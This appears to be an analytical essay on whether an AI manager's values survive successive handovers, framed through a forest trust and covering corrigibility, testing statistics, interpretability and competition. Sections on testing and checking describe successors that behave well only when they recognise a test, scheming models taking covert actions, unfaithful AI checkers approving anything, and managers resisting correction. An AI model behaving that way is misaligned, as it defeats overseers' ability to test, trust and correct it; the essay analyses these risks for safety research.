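Proving that a successor is safe to put in charge also requires a precise statement of what it must do, and nobody has a formula for "protects the forest as the landowner would have wished". A proof that the successor will maintain the number of hectares under trees would not rule out its felling the oaks and planting pines.

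Proof may be more useful for modest properties that engineers can write down. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that advances in software verification and language models make self-modifying programs worth reconsidering, provided that every modification must come with a proof. The fund could require a proof that no new version of the manager can transfer land without a second signature. That restriction would hold however the manager's values changed, but it wouldn't stop the manager from persuading the second person to sign.

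The argument from multiplying risks also depends on changes failing independently of one another. If there is a 99% chance that the method of making changes never fails, and a 1% chance that it fails on average once in ten thousand changes, the average failure rate is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving a billion changes is 99%. Whether failures are independent depends on their cause. Random slips in a long series of edits are independent, as Yudkowsky assumed, while a misunderstanding of what the owner wanted is either there from the start or not. Proofs can fail in this second way too, because one badly written definition of safety would make every proof in the series worthless.

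### Correction instead of exactness

Errors also need not accumulate if people can correct them. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that this property may be self-reinforcing. A roughly corrigible system would help its overseers find its remaining faults, so small errors would tend to shrink.

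This greatly reduces the slow drift that worried him in 2014. Steps that all go the same way would otherwise add up without limit. If each handover adds one step and a correction then removes half of the total deviation, the manager's values would never exactly match the original ones again, but they would always stay less than two steps away.

The chain is most vulnerable to a fault that makes a manager resist correction. Suppose that 1% of handovers introduce a fault, that one fault in a hundred is of this kind, and that the owner can repair all the others. The chain then has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking at each handover. Its chance of lasting a hundred handovers is 99%, compared with 37% if the owner could repair nothing, but its chance of lasting ten thousand is only 37%. Correction reduces the number of things that each handover has to get exactly right, perhaps to one, but every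 handover must still preserve the manager's willingness to accept correction.

Correction also needs a corrector who still has the original values. The landowner can do it while he is alive. After he dies, correction has to come from a record of his values or a fresh copy of the first manager, and the new manager has to accept the authority of a much less capable system. Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as another problem of trust, in which the AI has to be content to leave the humans' decisions alone. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has separate chapters on error-tolerant and highly reliable designs. An owner can pursue both, and it would be rash to rely on only one.

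### How much testing can establish

Without a proof, the owner has to try the successor out. Suppose each test is a simulated case drawn at random from the cases the manager will really face, and the successor makes a disastrous decision in a proportion *p* of them. It passes *n* tests in a row with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record satisfies

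$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate the owner wants to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

If each simulated case takes an hour, three million tests would take one copy of the successor 342 years. A thousand copies could finish in about four months, so the number is large but manageable. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tests. If the developer retrains the successor to remove the fault, the count starts again from zero because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

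Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a manager that makes 10,000 decisions a year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster over a century, because it makes a million decisions in that time. The owner can use the tests better by concentrating them on decisions that could do lasting harm. If the manager decides only two cases a year about land, a failure rate of one in 10,000 on those cases would mean about a 2% risk over a century, and 30,000 tests on land cases could rule out a higher rate.

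These figures hold only if the tests are independent and representative. Three million rewordings of a thousand basic situations are closer to a thousand tests than to three million, which would leave a failure rate of 0.3% possible in situations the testers didn't think of. The water company can also search for an offer the testers missed. No simulation today can include the technologies and arguments of the next century, so the bound applies only to a world like the simulated one.

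### Successors that recognise a test

A successor that wants to be approved has a reason to behave well during the tests, whatever it means to do later. If it can tell tests from real work, the number of tests it passes may mean very little. Let *r* be the proportion of tests that it recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence, so the bound becomes

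$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If the successor recognises 99% of three million tests (*r* = 99%), the owner can rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 but not one in a million. If it recognises every test, the owner can't rule out any failure rate.

Current models can tell to some extent when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat, so an AI manager would probably find its tests easier to recognize than a chatbot would. More capable models are likely to be better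 at this.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be facing a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement, so an owner who looked only at the two percentages might overestimate how well the training had worked.

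Testers can make a test harder to recognize by using real material. The fund could give the new manager thirty years of letters from the water company and see what it would have done. Better still, the old manager could keep control for several years while the new one works on live cases without knowing which of its decisions will take effect. A successor that waits until it is sure its choices count would then have to wait a long time. But the owner would also have to wait, because at two land cases a year, collecting the 300 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% would take 150 years.

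### Looking inside, and taking smaller steps

Inspecting a successor's internal computations might reveal an intention that its behaviour conceals. Researchers can already find some directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable traits, as Lu and colleagues did for the character of a helpful assistant. An inspector can be useful without understanding everything, since catching 90% of faulty designs would raise *f* from 0.9 to about 0.99.

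It is hard to know whether the inspection catches 90% of faults. Developers can measure this on models with planted faults, but a fault that arose naturally may look different inside the model. Training the successor until it passes the inspection also risks teaching it to hide the signs of a fault, so the inspector should keep some methods out of training.

Using several inspectors helps if they miss different problems. Copies of the old manager would miss the same ones, as they do when they vote, so a mix of people, older models and systems from different developers would be better.

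People also have limits as checkers. Tomasik doubts that a person who always had to approve big decisions would understand enough to form a sensible opinion. This gap in understanding is smallest when the successor is only slightly more capable than its checkers, which is a reason to move to a much better design in small steps.

Smaller steps mean more handovers, so they reduce the total risk only if each one is *much* safer. Suppose a single large jump in capability has a 10% risk of failure. Ten small steps with a 1% risk each have a total risk of almost 10%, about the same as the single jump. If the risk falls with the square of the step size, each small step has a risk of 0.1% and the total is about 1%. Risk could plausibly fall this fast, since a checker that can follow most of a successor's reasoning has far fewer places where it could miss a fault, but nobody has measured whether it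 does.

### Handing over the checking

At some point people will no longer be able to check the next design well, even in small steps, and AI systems will have to do it. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, discusses when that is safe in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He thinks human researchers should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents and leave aligning much more capable systems to those agents. People then have to judge only systems about as capable as they are, whose work they can still test and understand.

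This means the agents only have to check better than people would, and people understand the systems less and less. Suppose people would miss 30% of the faults in the next design and faithful AI checkers would miss 10%, but there is a 5% chance that the AI checkers are unfaithful and would approve anything. The AI checkers would then miss 14.5% of the faults on average, so the owner should let them take over the checking. If the chance that they are unfaithful were 25%, they would miss 32.5% on average, and people should keep the job for now.

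The comparison leaves out that people who miss a fault in one design may still catch one in the next, while unfaithful checkers would approve every later design and might choose faults that suit them. An owner who plans for many handovers should therefore demand much stronger evidence of the checkers' honesty than a single handover would justify, and should keep the power to dismiss them for as long as people can use it sensibly.

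## When to keep a manager and when to replace it

Even a carefully checked handover carries some risk, and an owner accepts that risk only because a newer manager would do the job better. Christiano's claim that a manager or its copies could persist "without significant disadvantage" applies to a world of stable technology, where a newer manager would be barely better. Whether the old manager's remaining disadvantage is significant depends on how risky it would be to replace it.

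### A rule for replacement

Here is a simple rule, with invented figures as an illustration. Suppose a new design would let the forest fund grow as fast as the rest of the economy, while under the old manager the fund grows more slowly by a fraction *s* each year. After *T* years with the old manager, the fund's share of the world's resources is only *e*^(−*sT*) times what it would have been. If the owner replaces the manager now, a faithful successor keeps the whole share and an unfaithful one loses all of it. The owner should replace the manager if keeping it would lose more than the handover is expected to lose:

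$$1-e^{-sT} \;>\; 1-f.$$

Over 50 years, a shortfall of 1% a year reduces the share by 39%. A handover with a fidelity of 0.9 has an expected loss of only 10%, so it is worth making. If the shortfall is 0.1% a year, the share falls by only 5%, and it is better to keep the manager.

| Yearly growth shortfall | Share lost over 50 years | Fidelity a handover needs to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | above 61% |
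| 0.5% | 22% | above 78% |
| 0.1% | 5% | above 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | above 99.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | above 99.95% |

As the shortfall nears zero, even a very good handover isn't worth its risk. So it can make sense to keep an old manager even when a newer one is plainly better, as long as the shortfall does less harm than a handover would risk. *A model of value drift* reaches a similar result for human generations. When each generation's preferences differ from the average by a random shock, people delegate to a later generation only if the shock is below a threshold.

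The rule is based only on the average outcome. With a 1% shortfall, the owner is choosing between 61% of the share for certain and a 90% chance of all of it, and someone who mainly wants the forest to survive might reasonably take the 61%. The owner could also give each manager half the fund. The expected share would be about 75%, and if the new manager turned out to be unfaithful, the old one would still have 30%, unless the new one used its half to attack the rest.

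Some losses are sudden. If the water company has a 1% chance each year of finding a loophole that ruins the fund, that risk costs as much on average as a 1% growth shortfall. A manager that invests well but is easy to cheat may need replacing sooner than you would expect from its returns.

An owner may also care less about the fund's share than about what the fund can do. If the fund grows by 1% a year and the world economy by 2%, the fund is 2.7 times as rich after a century, although its share has fallen to 37% of what it was. That is plenty to pay the same number of wardens at the same wages. But if wages and land prices rise as fast as the economy, the fund can afford only 37% as many wardens and 37% as much new land. Its opponents will also have more to spend on lawyers.

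### Replacing a manager more than once

The successor will fall behind too if designs keep improving. Suppose a new manager starts out level with the competition, and its growth shortfall increases by *k* for every year it stays in office. With *k* at 0.1%, a ten-year-old manager grows 1% more slowly than a new one. If the owner replaces the manager every *T* years, the expected share shrinks at an average yearly rate of

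$$\frac{kT}{2} + \frac{-\ln f}{T},$$

where the first term is the cost of falling behind and the second is the cost of risky handovers. The total is smallest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{-2\ln f}{k}}.$$

| Shortfall added per year in office | Best term, *f* = 0.9 | Expected share halves in | Best term, *f* = 0.99 | Expected share halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 years | 15 years | 1.4 years | 49 years |
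| 0.1% | 14.5 years | 48 years | 4.5 years | 155 years |
| 0.01% | 46 years | 151 years | 14 years | 489 years |
| 0.001% | 145 years | 477 years | 45 years | 1,546 years |

A better handover method makes it sensible to replace managers more often, which offsets part of the gain in safety. Cutting the risk of each handover to a tenth therefore makes the expected share last only about three times as long. An owner can slow the loss by choosing the right term, but however good the method, the share keeps shrinking as long as *k* stays above zero.

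Some improvements don't need a new manager. The owner can run the old one on faster hardware or let it consult a newer system about contract law. The old manager then has to judge advice that it may not fully understand, but it still makes the decisions. If these changes reduce the shortfall from 1% a year to 0.1%, a handover that was worthwhile before is no longer worthwhile.

### How far technology is from stable

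The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top during that period was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

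An owner who always used the best manager during those 28 months would have gone through 17 handovers. The original values would have had a 17% chance of surviving all of them if fidelity was 0.9, and an 84% chance if it was 0.99.

However, the count makes progress look more disruptive than it was. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top estimated score rises, even if the increase is within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, which scored 150.5. A half-point gain doesn't justify the risk of a handover. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the jumps between leading models now come faster but are smaller.

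Small steps still added up, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3, with a margin of error that didn't overlap with GPT-5's. An owner could have ignored most of the new leaders in those eight months, but one who ignored them all would have ended up with a clearly weaker manager. The turnover continued after June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, ranked two newly released models at the top, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

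These figures show that AI is nowhere near the state Christiano described, in which an owner could stop paying attention to new designs. They don't give a value for *s* or *k*, because nobody has measured how much wealth a manager loses by being ten points behind on an index of benchmarks. A manager that far behind may lose nothing when collecting firewood fees, but it could lose the valley in a lawsuit against an opponent with a better system. An owner who rents a manager may also be unable to keep an old one, because developers withdraw models from service, though they may preserve the files.

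### What would make it stable

Progress might end because nothing important is left to discover, a condition the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that reaching this point would remove one of the main causes of upheaval in history, since no new invention could upset the existing order. It adds that change should slow well before then, as inventors explore more of what is possible.

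A manager can stay in place once a better mind would gain little at its kind of work, even if technology keeps advancing elsewhere. Noughts and crosses reached that point long ago, because a player who knows the game can always force a draw, even against a supercomputer. Deciding when to thin a stand of pines may have a similar limit, set by how well anyone can predict the weather. Bargaining probably doesn't, because its results depend on how the manager compares with the other side. The fund might therefore keep the same forester for a thousand years but have to replace its negotiator repeatedly.

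For a manager to persist indefinitely, its yearly shortfalls must add up to a finite total over all time, as must the risks of successive handovers. Even a constant shortfall of 0.01% a year leaves the fund with only 37% of its original share after ten thousand years. If the shortfall starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, the fund ends up with 49% of its original share and keeps that forever. If it starts at 1% but takes 50 years to halve, 100 more to halve again, then 200 and so on, the share falls to 22% after a thousand years and below 1% after a million, even though technology keeps getting more stable throughout.

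People might also stop progress deliberately. A single world power could forbid better managers. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would be fairly likely to make one country or alliance far stronger than all the others. Rivals could instead ban better managers by treaty. Each side would build its military and police systems to enforce the treaty, and would need to inspect the other's systems to confirm that they were built to do the same. Inspectors can't yet read an AI's aims from its parameters well enough to confirm this.

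Suppose the forest fund and the water company agree to keep their present managers for 50 years. If the company secretly upgrades its manager and grows 1% a year faster as a result, the fund's wealth falls by 39% relative to the company's over that time. So each would want to inspect the other's computers. Even if both kept their word, a third party not bound by the agreement could outgrow them.

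A power that wants to freeze technology forever doesn't need to be able to do so at the start. Forethought describes a government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a 5% risk of losing power every decade has a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk is instead 5% per period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten thousand years and a 42% chance of lasting more than a million. It would still fall eventually unless the risk per period also declined.

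The tools that would let an AI manager preserve its values could also speed up change. Tomasik points out that people can rewrite a computer's goals and architecture far faster than evolution can alter a brain, so advanced AI might make goals drift sooner unless there are vigorous efforts to preserve them. A reader of Forethought's summary on LessWrong similarly objected that self-modification and the design of new minds would make society less stable. Both objections are fair if many powers compete and each can gain by changing its machines, but they are weaker if a single power decides which changes to allow.

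### Whether a mind wears out

If technology were stable, a manager's design would stay up to date, but the manager itself might still age. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by emulations of human brains. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible as they gain experience of one environment. After a few centuries of experience, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire, even if its hardware still worked perfectly and no better kind of emulation existed.

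Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double about once a month, so the skills that jobs require would change about as quickly. In Future Thinkers' interview *The Age of Em*, he explains that a worker would want to learn a job and then do it much the same way for a century or two. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human could fit a century's work into about 36 days. It would retire around the time its job had changed and its mind had become too rigid to learn a new one.

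If this applies to AI managers, it counts against "the same manager" persisting but much less against "copies thereof". Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. When the forest's manager became too rigid, the owner could restart it from a copy saved at its best age, with the values it had then. The owner wouldn't have to train a new manager from scratch either, since one trained copy can supply any number of later managers. As with any reset, the owner would still lose what the manager had learned since the copy was saved.

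Restarting works well only if the world hasn't changed too much. After a thousand years, a manager saved at its best might find every contract written in unfamiliar terms, and it would spend many of its most flexible years catching up. The owner could instead save a new copy each century, after the manager had caught up and before it became rigid. But each copy would carry any drift that had occurred since the last one, so a hundred successive copies would mean a hundred handovers, each with some risk.

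Nobody has built an emulation, and Hanson is generalising from brains and other adaptive systems. An AI whose parameters stay fixed while it works won't become rigid in this way, although it won't learn much either. We don't know how quickly a continually learning AI would age, and designers may be able to change the rate.

### Christiano's constant shares

A manager that keeps its values and never falls behind may still lose what it manages. In Christiano's naive model, values keep their share of the world's resources only if their holders reinvest. If some holders spend instead, their share shrinks until those with patient values own nearly everything, and after that the shares hardly move.

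This already causes trouble for the forest. Imagine a fund with 1% of the world's resources that reinvests all of it, while everyone else spends 1% of theirs every year. The fund would own half the world in about 460 years. But the landowner's fund also has to pay for wardens. If its manager spends 1% of the fund on them each year and everyone else reinvests everything, the fund's share falls to 37% of its starting value in a century. Even a perfectly faithful manager with the best technology would lose influence, because its owner wanted some of the money spent on the forest.

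The manager could save now and spend later, when the fund is larger. That suits an owner who wants as many trees as possible at some point in the future, but not one who loves these particular oaks, which won't survive the 460 years until the manager hires a warden.

Christiano thought machines would bring the world much closer to his model. If machines did all the work, wages would no longer dilute an owner's share, because someone with 1% of all capital would own about 1% of the machines and receive 1% of what they earned. He also thought machines would probably win political representation, because they could argue as persuasively as people and seem as sympathetic. If 1% of them shared the owner's values, he saw no particular reason why politics should reduce that share.

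Expecting machines to be both property and voters is consistent, even though voters usually keep their own wages, because Christiano counts values rather than legal owners. A machine that keeps its wages and spends them on the forest serves the landowner's values just as well as a machine he owns. But handover fidelity then matters even more, because the landowner would have no property rights to enforce if the machine's values changed.

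### Why an average is not enough

People get different returns on their investments. Tomasik writes that some will buy Google and others Pets.com. Christiano accepted a similar point from a commenter, Niel Bowerman, and replied that his argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation". The actual shares could vary considerably.

That is a much bigger concession than it sounds. Suppose the fund's share rises or falls by half every decade, with equal probability. Its expected share never changes, because a few very lucky funds keep the average up. But five good decades and five bad ones leave a fund with only 24% of the share it started with, and its chance of being ahead after a century is 17%.

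If two gamblers with 1 and 99 coins bet one coin at a time on fair tosses until one of them has everything, the poorer gambler's expected holding stays at one coin, but he has a 99% chance of ending with nothing. Over a long enough time, a fund with 1% of the world's resources faces the same odds if its share keeps fluctuating with no expected gain or loss and the fluctuations never die down. A share that is "static in expectation" is good enough for someone asking whether influence today is worth having, but an owner who wants these values to last also needs the chance of losing everything to be low.

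Owning a little of everything would let the fund grow at the same rate as the world economy whichever company wins, but Tomasik argues that this is only a partial remedy, because some investments are hard to buy. Ordinary investors can't easily get a share of a company that three friends have just founded, and some influence isn't for sale at all, such as the influence that comes from having been at college with a future president.

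New kinds of wealth widen the gap. Britain's landowners held much of the country's capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution, because much of that capital was land. Factories and railways then made fortunes for other people, and even a landowner with a share of every estate in England would have missed them. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, existing owners capture 90% of the new wealth and newcomers take the rest. The existing owners grow richer, but their combined share of the total falls by 5% per doubling and halves after about 14 doublings. At 3% growth, that takes more than three centuries. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, it would take a little over a year.

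Christiano anticipated part of this. He considered the objection that owners lose some of what they create. He answered that if accidents destroy it, everyone grows more slowly. An economy that grows by 2% a year but loses 1% to accidents really grows by 1%. If other people pick it up, then being a "random person" on the lookout for windfalls is valuable. In a world of machines, these "random people" are another kind of capital, so someone with 1% of all resources can own 1% of them too.

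So the forest fund should own its share of future founders as well as existing companies. This would work if founders were machines that anyone could buy at a fair price before their ideas proved valuable. It works less well if founders know more about their prospects than investors do, because a founder with a very good idea will prefer to keep the company. It also fails if some machines own themselves and have their own values.

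### War, confiscation and coalitions

Ben Kuhn, another commenter quoted by Tomasik, raised the problem of shocks such as the World Wars, which destroy some people's capital and spare others'. Christiano answered that wiping out half of all capitalists at random would not change anyone's expected share. Tomasik objected that wars don't strike at random. People with similar values tend to live near one another and lose their property together, and Germany suffered as it did in the Second World War partly because of its rulers' values. A fund can reduce this risk by spreading its investments and the copies of its manager across the world, but the forest remains exposed to local shocks because it can't be moved.

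Christiano's model also depends on property rights surviving. Tomasik notes that almost every political institution that once seemed robust has ended, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. He doesn't think such a collapse would necessarily stop AI development, since armies might continue it after companies gave up. Revolutions have often taken a ruling class's wealth without destroying the technology that produced it.

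Governments can also end a fund peacefully, even if its manager is immortal. Christiano himself thought that a large, long-lived investment fund was quite likely to be "dismantled for the good of the people alive today". The law has long limited how far the dead can control property. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, a private gift failed unless it was certain to take effect, if it ever did, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the owner made it. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, and some American states now allow private trusts to do the same. But a court can give a charity a new purpose if the old one becomes impossible to carry out.

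A growing share may attract enemies. Tomasik compares this with the balance of power between states, where weaker countries unite against one that threatens to dominate. The patient fund that would own half the world in 460 years is an obvious target, and other people would probably act against it well before then. Tomasik adds that weaker powers can also decide to join the strongest instead. Either way, gains and losses aren't equally likely, so the expected share doesn't stay constant.

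Christiano conceded this too. He wrote that even if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might coordinate to stamp it out, and the arrival of machine intelligence would not change that. Tomasik asked whether ordinary redistribution is already an example, with the rich as the 10%. In the same discussion, Christiano was more doubtful about his claim than in his original post, saying "I don't think it's too likely to be true".

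Modest aims may last longer than ambitious ones, even if both have equally faithful managers. A fund that must own everything to be safe gives everyone else a reason to destroy it, while one that only defends its own valley threatens few people.

### Competition between values that never change

A more general objection is Hanson's 2018 remark, quoted by Tomasik, that competition would shift influence even among AIs whose values are protected from internal drift.

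Ten funds might start at equal size, each with a manager whose values never change. Nine protect forests and grow by 2% a year. The tenth grows by 2.5% because its owner doesn't mind selling timber. Its share of the total would rise from 10% to 23% in 200 years and to 94% in a thousand. Most resources would then belong to a fund that sells timber instead of to funds that protect forests, even though every handover was perfect.

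Accurate copying doesn't prevent this and may even contribute to it. Natural selection requires traits that differ, that affect growth and that pass from one generation to the next. Exact copies pass on everything, so a value that slows growth slows it in every later generation too. The timber fund might lose its advantage by accident if managers' values drifted at random, but not if they were copied perfectly.

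Hanson's picture of an emulated economy shows how strong the effect could be. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. He thinks emulations would tend to be smart, hard-working and religious because people like that are more productive. Employers would copy the religious ones more often, so they wouldn't have to persuade any emulation to become religious. This is a forecast from economic theory about minds that don't exist, but it depends only on employers being free to choose whom they copy.

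An owner facing this kind of competition can keep the fund faithful to its purpose and let it shrink, or let the manager sell some timber to keep up. If the fund sells a little more each time a rival does, it eventually becomes a timber company, even though its manager still sincerely wants to protect trees. Each sale might be the correct decision by the owner's own values, because the fund can't protect trees without money.

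Several conditions could weaken the pressure. Funds might agree not to compete on timber sales, or a government might forbid those sales. Values might also stop affecting growth if all managers, whatever their ultimate goals, invested the same way and postponed their spending. Competition also matters much less if richer rivals can't take what the fund already has.

### Holding on to territory

Forethought and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) both describe defence dominance as a way for shares to last. International-relations scholars call a situation defence-dominant if holding territory is much easier than taking it. In such a world, a manager that falls behind by 1% a year loses wealth relative to its neighbours but keeps its land.

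*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems could be easier to defend than to attack. The distances are enormous, an attacker would struggle to hit a precise target from light years away, and a defender could surround itself with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever first settled a star might then keep it indefinitely. Forethought points out that an early rule for dividing up the stars, such as first come first served or an auction, would matter for an extremely long time, because it would turn a temporary lead in power or money into permanent ownership.

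This is the best answer to Tomasik's examples of war and hostile coalitions, though it rests on a guess about weapons that nobody has built. Forethought acknowledges that defence has held the advantage before, with castles and later with trenches, and that new methods of attack ended it each time. The advantage would have to last until attackers could gain nothing more from new technology. Owners could also still trade or give away their stars, so others might persuade a manager to hand over its stars without having to defeat it.

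The forest fund is in a much weaker position than the owner of a star, because it can't defend its valley by force and holds it only because courts recognise its title. AI systems that permanently enforced a constitution could protect that title, and Forethought suggests that a state could keep them faithful to it with stored copies and checks against the original version. But then the valley is safe only if *those* systems keep their values through every copy, reset and replacement, and the people who wrote the constitution cared about trusts like the landowner's.
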